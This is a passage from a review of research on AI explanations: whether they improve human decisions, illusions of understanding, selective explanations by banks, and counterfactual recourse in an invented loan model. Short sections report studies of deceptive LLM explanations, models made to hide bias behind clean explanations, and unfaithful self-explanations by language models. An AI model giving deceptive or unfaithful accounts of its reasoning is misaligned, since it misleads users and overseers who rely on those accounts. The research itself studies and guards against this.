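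The difference between the last two figures was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But clinicians who saw explanations of a biased model still did much worse than with no model.

### Meta-analysis and trials since 2024

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles on decisions between two options and measured effects in standard deviations of accuracy. For example, if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points.

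People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with predictions and explanations than with no support. Compared with predictions alone, adding explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would be less than one percentage point in the example. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found that adding explanations had little effect.

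The true average effect may be even smaller than 0.09. The average was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The better studies therefore make a large average benefit unlikely. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but the differences between these types were not significant.

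When Haag removed the five most extreme results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average barely moved. There is therefore little sign that explanations make a big difference on a large group of the tasks researchers have tried. The average can still hide individual tasks on which explanations help a lot. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite a 2024 experiment in which explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking task.

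A small effect on accuracy doesn't mean that explanations leave behaviour unchanged. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, $r$ the rate at which people accept right predictions, and $w$ the rate at which they accept wrong ones, which is their over-reliance. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w).$$

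Suppose the model is right 75% of the time. An explanation that raises $r$ by 4 percentage points adds 3 points to accuracy, but if it also raises $w$ by 12 points, the gain disappears. An explanation that raises both rates by 4 points improves accuracy by 2 points without helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They could get the same gain by deferring to the model a little more often.

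Marusich and colleagues found signs of this kind of cancellation with explanations written by a language model. They had 320 people decide whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right 67% to 76% of the time, and for some participants it added an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

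In a study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the model's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. With explanations worded to be extremely persuasive, reliance seemed to level off, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and decisions took longer. The researchers had expected more persuasive wording to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

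Newer models came out before Marusich and colleagues finished collecting data. The researchers compared GPT-4o's explanations with texts from the newer models and don't expect substantially different results, but they haven't tested the newer texts on people.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also looked at under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. In a randomised experiment, it compared advice alone with advice plus feature-based explanations, example-based explanations or both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations improved any form of reliance.

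### Answers that are easy to check

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues think people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. If checking a prediction takes nearly as much effort as doing the task alone, people may accept the prediction without checking it. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Over-reliance also depended on how much money participants could earn for a right answer.

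Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, anyone can follow a path drawn through a maze to check whether it crosses a wall, but a heat map highlighting a wrinkle on a face doesn't let anyone confirm that the person is 52. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

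Lending is one of those tasks, because a loan officer can't yet know whether the applicant will repay. At most, the officer can check some of the facts behind a prediction. If the explanation cites a missed payment, they can look up whether the applicant missed it.

This account fits the negative results well. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, for example, the faithful maps were no more useful than the random ones for checking an age. The account is also compatible with the argument about the alien, because an explanation makes an answer easier to check only for people who know something about the task. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* points out that the research behind the account had examined only over-reliance. An explanation that is easy to check ought to help people accept good advice too, but that needs to be tested separately.

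On this account, an explanation can also improve a user's decisions without helping them understand the model. A path through a maze is worth checking even if the AI found it by a different method or by luck. The path gives the user evidence for the answer, so, like the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, it can help without being faithful.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

The experiments on joint decisions test whether an explanation improves the decision it accompanies, but an explanation might also teach people something they can use later without the model. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. They searched its activations for patterns corresponding to strategic concepts, and kept those that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing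 from human games.

In a study published in 2025, four grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally faced new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, by differing amounts. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as an example of interpretability research with a concrete, tested use.

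The result is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. The scoring also treated AlphaZero's choice as correct, so the study tested whether players could predict AlphaZero as much as whether they played better chess. AlphaZero is strong enough that players who predict its moves better probably also play better. But a loan model's decisions may be wrong, so predicting them would not be the same as deciding well, and a loan officer who learned to imitate the model would also learn its mistakes.

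Like the people in the maze, the grandmasters could check what they saw, because they knew enough to work through the moves on the board. Nobody described the concepts to them in words, so they had to infer them from examples, as Lombrozo's participants did with the robots.

### Why proxy tasks and ratings mislead

Real decisions are expensive to study, so researchers often use a proxy task, such as having people predict the model's output (forward simulation), or ask people what they think of the explanations. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared these methods with actual decisions, using an AI that helped people judge the fat content of meals from photos. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed either, even when the ratings came from the decision task.

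One reason is that a proxy task makes people study the explanation, because they have to guess the AI's answer and have little other information to use. When people have to judge a meal, they look at the meal and may ignore the explanation if reading it seems like too much work.

Predicting a model's answer and deciding whether to follow it also call for different knowledge. In a real decision the person can already see the model's answer, so being able to predict it helps only if they can also recognise when it is wrong. The participants studied by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict the small transparent model best, but were no better at deciding when to follow it. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of another model's reasoning, compared with raw SHAP values, but did not affect whether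 they agreed with its decisions.

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is still the right test for someone who needs to anticipate the model, such as an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would be enough for approval. Haag left forward simulation studies out of his meta-analysis, so the small average effect he found doesn't apply to them.

Ratings are harder to defend as a measure of usefulness, because a high rating may reflect only a feeling of having understood. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the model gave its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in students' accuracy at predicting the model's answers, which is consistent with no relationship. The students gave the combined explanations some of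 the highest ratings, although those explanations did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants in Chu and colleagues' study rated random heat maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.37 they gave faithful ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a more direct design. It reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages within a single decision, so researchers can see what the explanation adds once people know the prediction, and whether it helps them recover from the AI's errors. A bank could run the same test on its loan officers, but it would have to wait years to learn which borrowers repaid, and it would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

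## How explanations produce confidence without understanding

The students who gave high ratings to explanations that barely helped them may have felt they understood the model. People often wrongly feel they understand something, even an object they use every day.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they know how things work in much more detail than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. After learning to use a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again. *The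 Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that ratings fell strongly each time participants reconsidered them, and that many were shocked at how little they knew.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil suggests several reasons. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out at once whether they can, but an explanation of how a car's brakes work has no obvious end. A person can grasp that the brakes slow the wheels, feel they have had an insight, and assume they also know what the brake lines and pads do. People looking at a bicycle can see how its parts connect, and they mistake what they see for what they know from memory. They also rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they have few past failures to learn from.

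Everyday language makes it easier to mistake knowing how to use something for understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. A person who can operate the speaker may therefore say they know how it works.

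Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that the drop can't be due only to people noticing gaps in their knowledge of the device they try to explain, which is the usual interpretation. In one experiment, 327 people rated their understanding of six devices, then either explained one of them or copied out a description of a bedroom. Those who explained a device lowered their average rating for it from 3.47 to 3.11. They lowered their ratings for the other five devices at least as much, from 3.47 to 3.03, although explaining a helicopter can't show people what they don't know about zippers. People who copied the description also lowered their ratings, from 3.56 to 3.37.

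Explaining seems to make people more modest in general, and about half of the drop in their ratings occurs without any explaining. Their original ratings may still have been far too high, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much they overestimated, because it doesn't compare their ratings with what they can actually do.

### Whether the feeling of understanding is evidence

The philosopher J. D. Trout, who gave the examples of black bile and astrology, argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is true. People tend to be overconfident, which can produce this sense whether the explanation is right or wrong. Trout suggested that philosophers of science should give up the notion of understanding.

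Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of explanation. Trout relies on a general bias towards overconfidence, and some psychologists have criticised the methods used to show that bias. Keil's experiments support Trout's conclusion better, because they show that people specifically overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. But Ylikoski sees no reason to give up understanding itself, since the feeling of understanding is only a fallible sign of it.

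The feeling of understanding is also useful, because it lets people stop looking for an explanation when they know enough. This saves effort with a can opener, where a wrong idea of the mechanism does little harm. But a loan applicant who feels that the bank's explanation for a refusal makes sense has no reason to ask for another, so the flaws in a bad explanation can go unnoticed.

### Attributions and their readers

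Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading feature attributions. Their participants, who had no technical training, played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of default risk and shading that showed the SHAP value of each feature. The model combined 100 decision trees, used seven features and was right 83% of the time. The researchers observed 40 participants in person and then ran the study online with another 107. Participants reported less understanding of the model after the researchers tested them on it.

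Just asking people twice can cause some of a drop like this, as Meyers and colleagues' copying group shows. Chromik and colleagues also propose reasons why attributions in particular should mislead. Each set of SHAP values concerns one applicant, so readers have to piece together the model's general behaviour. They remember a simplified pattern that may not fit the cases they haven't seen. They also know which features the model uses, and can easily mistake this for knowing how it combines them.

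The invented loan model shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender sees that three applicants with savings of 10, 15 and 20 have savings attributions of +0.5, +1.25 and +2, compared with the average applicant. The lender reads each number correctly and concludes that every extra 5 of savings adds 0.75 points. By that rule, savings of 40 would have an attribution of +5, but the true attribution is 0.

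Experience with machine learning doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools on data containing common faults that the researchers had planted, and then surveyed another 197. One fault replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, so the model learned to treat being 38 as a sign of high income. Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and they often trusted the charts too much. Some used the charts to explain away oddities that should have made them suspicious. Chromik and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanations encouraged quick, intuitive judgement instead of analysis.

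### Explanations with no content

An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that an explanation may not need to contain any information to persuade people. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if it was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. The empty reason made no difference when the researcher had 20 pages to copy, so people apparently listened more carefully when the favour was bigger.

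Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain the recommendation was.

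| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where people who had learned nothing about the algorithm were at least as likely to feel they understood it as people who had learned something. But each group had only ten people, so the difference between 8 and 6 means little, and Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results.

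The salad choices are also harder to interpret than they look. The empty text included the claim that people would get the best result by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it is still a reason to choose the salad. All four people in this group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Other experiments found limits to the effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. People tended to follow their own intuitions, and those who saw the unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, that a classifier's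 accuracy mattered more for trust than its transparency, and that meaningful explanations couldn't trick users into trusting a bad classifier. The trust people reported also didn't match how they behaved.

These results may be compatible. Anyone can have an opinion about a song, and users can often notice when a classifier keeps making mistakes. People planning a stranger's diet have little to compare the recommendation with, and a mistake doesn't affect them. If that is why the empty explanations worked, a loan applicant would fall between these groups, because they care a great deal about the decision but have almost no way to check the bank's reason for it.

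Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This would improve many studies with little extra effort, because without the empty explanations researchers cannot tell whether an explanation raised trust through its content or merely by being there.

### Conclusions that the explanation did not contain

Faithful, informative explanations can also mislead. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested what 200 people concluded from four kinds of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a plot of its decision boundary, a counterfactual, and a chart of feature importance. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough for the explanations to be entirely faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another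 about something it did not specify.

Participants did better on what the explanations conveyed than on what the explanations left open. Feature importance and the decision boundary were the easiest to understand, and also the most misleading. Counterfactual explanations and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to follow, but participants drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them. With only four kinds of explanation, which also differ in what they leave open, it is difficult to be sure that clarity itself caused the mistakes.

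People who correctly judged statements about what the explanation conveyed were more confident than those who misjudged them. But when the explanation left something open, people who drew unsupported conclusions about it were more confident than those who didn't, so readers' confidence is least useful for telling them when they have gone beyond the explanation.

Counterfactual explanations can produce confidence without understanding. An applicant who learns that an income of 45 would have been enough may conclude that income was the main reason for the refusal. That doesn't follow, because in the invented loan model the applicant would also have got the loan with no missed payment.

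### Illusions of understanding in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who use machine learning may be subject to similar illusions. They reviewed proposals to have AI search the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse large datasets and evaluate other scientists' work, and warned that scientists could produce more research while understanding less.

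Part of Messeri and Crockett's argument extends Rozenblit and Keil's finding. People easily confuse knowledge they can access with knowledge they possess, so a scientist with a model that predicts a phenomenon well may believe they understand the phenomenon. Messeri and Crockett add two illusions that concern science as a whole. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe the tools are objective, although the tools reflect their training data and their builders' choices. If many fields adopt the same methods, too few people may be left working in other ways to notice what the methods miss.

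These problems are arguably much older than AI. Ylikoski argued in 2009 that scientists probably share the illusion of depth, because they depend on specialists whose work they can't assess and have no expert answer to check their own explanations against. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. If scientists already rely on colleagues whose work they can't assess, relying on a model may not be a new kind of risk. Still, a scientist can ask a colleague what would happen in another case and get an answer from someone who has thought about it. Colleagues who trained in different places also tend to make different mistakes, while a widely used model could lead everyone to make the same one.

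Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, also find such illusions throughout science, and think that precise models make them worse because accurate prediction feels like explanation. In one of their examples, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice results was most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation in words was wrong and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different versions of the problem. Because his answer to the original question was right, only what-if questions would have revealed the error.

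Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from illusions just because their explanations are incomplete. All explanations are incomplete, and scientists who treat a theory as provisional and look for results that would refute it need not be deceived about how much they know. Heck thinks that formal models help expose illusions, and that registering predictions before collecting data does too. This seems to contradict Shiffrin and colleagues' view of models, but a precise model can expose an illusion when its exact predictions fail, and create one when people treat its successes as proof that they know the cause. Heck's reply describes a careful scientist, though, while Messeri and Crockett worry about how scientists will behave when a convenient tool rewards them for producing results quickly.

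### Asking people to explain or predict first

The best-tested remedy for the illusion is having people explain something before they rate their understanding of it, which lowers their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil also warned some participants that a test was coming, and those participants' ratings still fell, but by less. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that just wording the question so that it clearly concerns mechanism also lowers people's sense of understanding.

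None of this improves people's understanding. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tried getting participants to think about how the parts of a thing relate, but the participants' explanations stayed shallow. Explaining one device also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other devices, so it may make them doubt things they do know. A developer who fails to explain one part of a network could lose confidence in a correct account of another part.

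Lower confidence may not change what people do either. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who had to explain how a political policy would work rated their understanding of it lower and moved towards more moderate opinions. Later attempts to repeat the study found the same drop in ratings but no shift towards moderate opinions. Similarly, a loan officer who admits to not understanding the model might still follow it.

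Prediction has an advantage here because someone can check it against the true answer. The lender who thinks every extra 5 of savings is worth another 0.75 points could explain this rule fluently without noticing any gap in their understanding. Asking them to predict the attribution for savings of 40, then showing them the true figure, would reveal the mistake and teach them something. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, participants corrected the model's errors better when they had estimated the price before seeing the model, though estimating made them think about the apartment rather than how the model worked.

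It isn't clear how much such practice would improve people's judgement of their own understanding. Ylikoski is doubtful, because research on reading shows that people find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text. Xuan and colleagues suggest changing the explanation instead, by stating its limits and adding other explanations that fill the gaps. For example, a counterfactual explanation could carry a note that it doesn't rank the reasons for the refusal. This seems worth testing, but researchers would have to check that readers heed the warning.

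### When the explainer chooses

The misunderstandings described so far can arise without anyone intending them. But a bank that wants to avoid complaints has an interest in what applicants believe, and it usually decides which explanation they get. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, calls a context adversarial if the provider and the recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests. A developer debugging their own model is in a cooperative context, because they have no interest in misleading themselves.

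They argue that many explanations of one decision can be defensible at once. The provider chooses a method, its settings and the comparison group, and each choice can change the explanation. A complicated model has no agreed true explanation that would show which choice is right. The applicant therefore can't accuse the provider of lying, even if the provider tried ten explanations and kept the most convenient one.

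The invented loan model is simple enough to show how much choice this leaves. A bank embarrassed that its model penalises savings above 20 could report the +1.5 that savings get against the average applicant, not the −0.5 they get against someone who just qualifies, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect a penalty. The bank could also truthfully report any of these counterfactual explanations:

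- With an income of 45, the applicant would have got the loan.
- With no missed payment, the applicant would have got the loan.
- With an income of 40 and savings of only 20, the applicant would have got the loan.

Only the last one reveals that the model rewards some people for having less money. The bank can leave it out without saying anything false.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuited to holding providers legally accountable when interests conflict. An examiner with access to the model can test it instead of relying on the provider's explanation. Without that access, the examiner can't tell whether the provider chose the explanation fairly. A regulator could limit that choice by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. Banks would then find it harder to choose the explanation that suited them, but the fixed method would still be useful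 for only some questions, and a bank could adapt its model so that the method produced favourable explanations.

A provider can go beyond selection and deceive people more directly. Researchers have shown that a biased model can be made to produce explanations that show no sign of bias. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, which found that explanations hiding a model's unfairness could win people's trust in it. Teaching these readers to interpret explanations better wouldn't help, because they may understand the explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

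### False explanations from language models

Language models can easily write a plausible reason for almost any answer. In an experiment published in 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 589 people make 11,780 judgements about whether news headlines were true. An AI gave participants its own verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and gave some of them an explanation as well. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict did by itself. They also changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did.

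The comparison with a bare verdict is more informative because it isolates the effect of the false reasons. The comparison with honest explanations is harder to interpret. If people already believe a true headline, an honest explanation can't strengthen their belief much, but a deceptive one can weaken it a lot, which may account for part of the difference. Danry and colleagues also found that explanations with invalid logic were less credible and had less effect, so readers weren't accepting just any text.

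*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, tested whether the truth has an advantage in conversation. People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

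These experiments tested claims about the world, so readers could compare a headline or a conspiracy theory with what they already knew. They would have much less to go on if a language model gave a false account of how it reached an answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers don't reflect the process behind the output, and that believing they do can cause serious harm.

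### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Using an explanation to change someone's mind isn't necessarily manipulative. A doctor who explains why a treatment is necessary wants the patient to accept it, and an honest bank that explains a refusal may want the customer to accept the decision. Unlike an honest persuader, a manipulator would keep using an explanation that worked even after learning that it was false.

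This test also covers empty explanations. Adrian Weller, whom Eiband and colleagues quote, worried that a company might use one "as a psychological tool to soothe users". Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app might use empty explanations as placeholders until it knows enough about a new user to give a real one. A placeholder may contain nothing false, but it could raise trust in a bad algorithm as easily as in a good one. An app that used placeholders to raise trust would be manipulating people, which it could avoid by telling them it had no explanation yet.

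Explanations that are true but selective are the hardest to classify. Every explanation leaves things out, so selection alone can't be manipulation. It becomes manipulation when the explainer chooses a true statement because it is likely to lead readers to a wrong conclusion. The bank that reports +1.5 for savings, expecting the applicant to think that saving more would help, is manipulating the applicant even though the number is correct. It is relying on the kind of over-interpretation that Xuan and colleagues measured.

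An applicant can look at what the bank discloses, even though its motives are hidden. A bank has little to gain from telling an applicant that savings above 20 lowered their score, since the applicant may complain about the rule. If the bank says so anyway and lets the applicant try other figures in the model, the applicant can check the explanation rather than take it on trust.

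## What explanations let the person decided about do

An applicant who has been refused a loan may want to know what to change before applying again, or may think the refusal was wrong and want the bank to reverse it. Researchers often propose counterfactual explanations for both purposes, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 45". This gives the applicant a target, but reaching it may not get them the loan.

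### The nearest input with another outcome

Any decision has many counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues prefer one that changes the input as little as possible, and they find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ is an altered version of it, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score the applicant needed. The first term is large when the altered data miss that score, and $d$ is the distance between the altered data and the real data. A computer solves the problem for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves it again until the score is close enough to $y'$. This is much like training a model, except that the search adjusts the data instead of the model's parameters.

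$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, measures how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features, and such answers are easier to explain to a layperson.

In the invented loan model, the applicant has an income of 30, savings of 25 and one missed payment, and needs a score of 5. Suppose the bank divides changes in income by 5, changes in savings by 10 and changes in missed payments by 1. (If most applicants had never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation would be zero, so the bank would have to choose the last number in some other way.)

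| Change | Distance | New score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Income of 40 and savings of 20 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Income of 45 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The search returns the first row, which is useless as advice because the applicant can't go back and make the payment on time. The next nearest option is to earn 10 more and have 5 less in savings. Moving 5 out of savings adds 0.5 to the score, so an income of 40 is then enough. The applicant could leave the money with a relative until the bank had decided, but this would not make them any more likely to repay the loan. If the bank divided changes in savings by 4, the third row would be nearer than the second, so the order of the advice depends on how the bank measures distance.

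Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers were already using much the same search that finds counterfactuals to fool image classifiers. Changes to many pixels that people can barely see can make a classifier label a picture differently. This seems to happen because the altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real images, so a counterfactual has to describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since a single one may mention only facts they can't change.

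### Changes that a person can make

Recourse is a course of action by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for it by limiting the search to changes a person could actually make:

$$\min_a\; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1 \;\text{ and }\; a \in A(x).$$

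The action $a$ is a list of changes to the person's features, +1 means approval, and $A(x)$ is the set of changes available to someone with features $x$. A person can gain a doctorate, for example, but can't lose one, lower their age or hold a fraction of a credit card. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of options a flipset. In their invented example, a person could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, paying down a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

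For linear models, one program either finds the easiest change a refused applicant could make to get approved or proves that no such change exists. In experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second. The proof matters because an ordinary search may miss a change that exists. An auditor could run the program on a sample of refused applicants and count how many have no way to get approved.

A model can leave people without recourse even if anyone can read its formula. In the loan model, savings add at most 3 points, so an applicant with three missed payments needs an income of at least 80. If they can't realistically earn more than 60, they can't get the loan while the missed payments stay on their record. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and doesn't give everybody the same answer. But features that people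 can't change can make predictions more accurate and are harder to manipulate, so banks have reasons to use them.

Ustun and colleagues do not claim that a flipset explains the decision. The actions it lists needn't address the main reasons for the refusal, and they reveal little about how the model works. This supports the idea that people can have control with very little understanding, as long as the listed actions work as promised.

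### Actions with side effects

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if certain facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same, but when people act, other things often change too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that people can learn from such an explanation where they need to get to but not how to get there.

In one example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000. This person has $200,000, so the nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts five times, and the total reaches $225,000. Anyone who followed the salary counterfactual would have aimed for a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 was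 enough.

Side effects can also make the advice fail. The loan applicant is told that an income of 45 would have been enough, finds a better job and applies again. But earning more has also let them increase their savings from 25 to 30. Their income now contributes 4.5 points, their savings contribute 2, and the missed payment takes off 2, so their score is 4.5 and the bank refuses them again. If savings keep rising by a third of any extra income, the applicant needs an income of 52.5. If they instead spent all the extra income and kept their savings at 25, an income of 45 would get them the loan.

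Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that a counterfactual names will in general produce the person it describes only if none of those features affects any others. They propose to search over actions instead:

$$A^* \in \arg\min_A\; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_A) \neq f(x).$$

$A$ is now a set of interventions, such as raising one's income to a given level, and $x_A$ is what the person's features would be after those interventions and all their effects. To calculate $x_A$, one first works out from the person's current data what is particular to them. In the example, saving 30% of $75,000 would give $22,500, so $2,500 of this person's $25,000 balance comes from elsewhere. One then sets the salary to its new value, keeps the $2,500 fixed, and recalculates the balance.

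The proposal corrects a real mistake, but it requires a lot of knowledge. Karimi and colleagues assume that one knows exactly how each feature depends on the others and that no unrecorded factor influences several of them at once. A bank may be able to estimate how much borrowers save out of a pay rise on average, but this applicant might have children to support and save less. Wachter and colleagues designed their method to work without causal knowledge, so its explanations are easy to produce and true of the model, but they can be bad advice.

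A cautious bank could therefore say that an income of 45 would be enough only if the applicant's savings stayed at 25. It could also let the applicant enter several figures at once. The applicant knows better than the bank how a new job would affect their savings, so they could try both changes together without anyone building a causal model.

### Improvement, gaming and retraining

Moving savings to a relative and finding a better job can both raise the score. The better job probably also lowers the risk of default, because a higher income makes it easier to repay. Moving the savings changes only the score, which researchers call gaming. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome.

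This would be a sensible rule for the bank, though it isn't obvious that the applicant does anything wrong by gaming a bad rule. If the model penalises savings above 20 only because of a quirk in the training data, moving the money corrects the bank's mistake, but if people who borrow despite large savings do default more often, moving it hides a risk. The applicant usually can't tell which is true, and the bank may not know either.

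Gaming a model also tends to stop working as more people do it. If many applicants move money out of savings, savings will become a worse predictor of who repays, and the bank will eventually retrain the model. Banks also retrain for many other reasons. Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, so they don't guarantee that the advice will still work for someone who needs a year to follow it.

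Counterfactual advice is especially fragile when a model is retrained, because a search for the smallest sufficient change usually stops at the threshold. The applicant with an income of 45 scores exactly 5. If next year's model divides income by 11 instead of 10, they score about 4.6 and the bank refuses them. Without the missed payment, they would have scored about 5.2 under the new model, because that change left some margin under the old one. A bank could add a margin to its advice, but the applicant would then have to do more than the current model requires. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the consequences of retraining, which it controls.

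### Whether recourse brings better outcomes

Ustun, Karimi and their colleagues studied what would happen if a person followed the advice. Their results don't establish that people given such advice follow it or end up better off than people who get an ordinary refusal. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), a paper on personalising recourse, cites two studies of people's responses, one on how they react to AI decisions that come with actionable explanations and another on how they experience customising their recourse.

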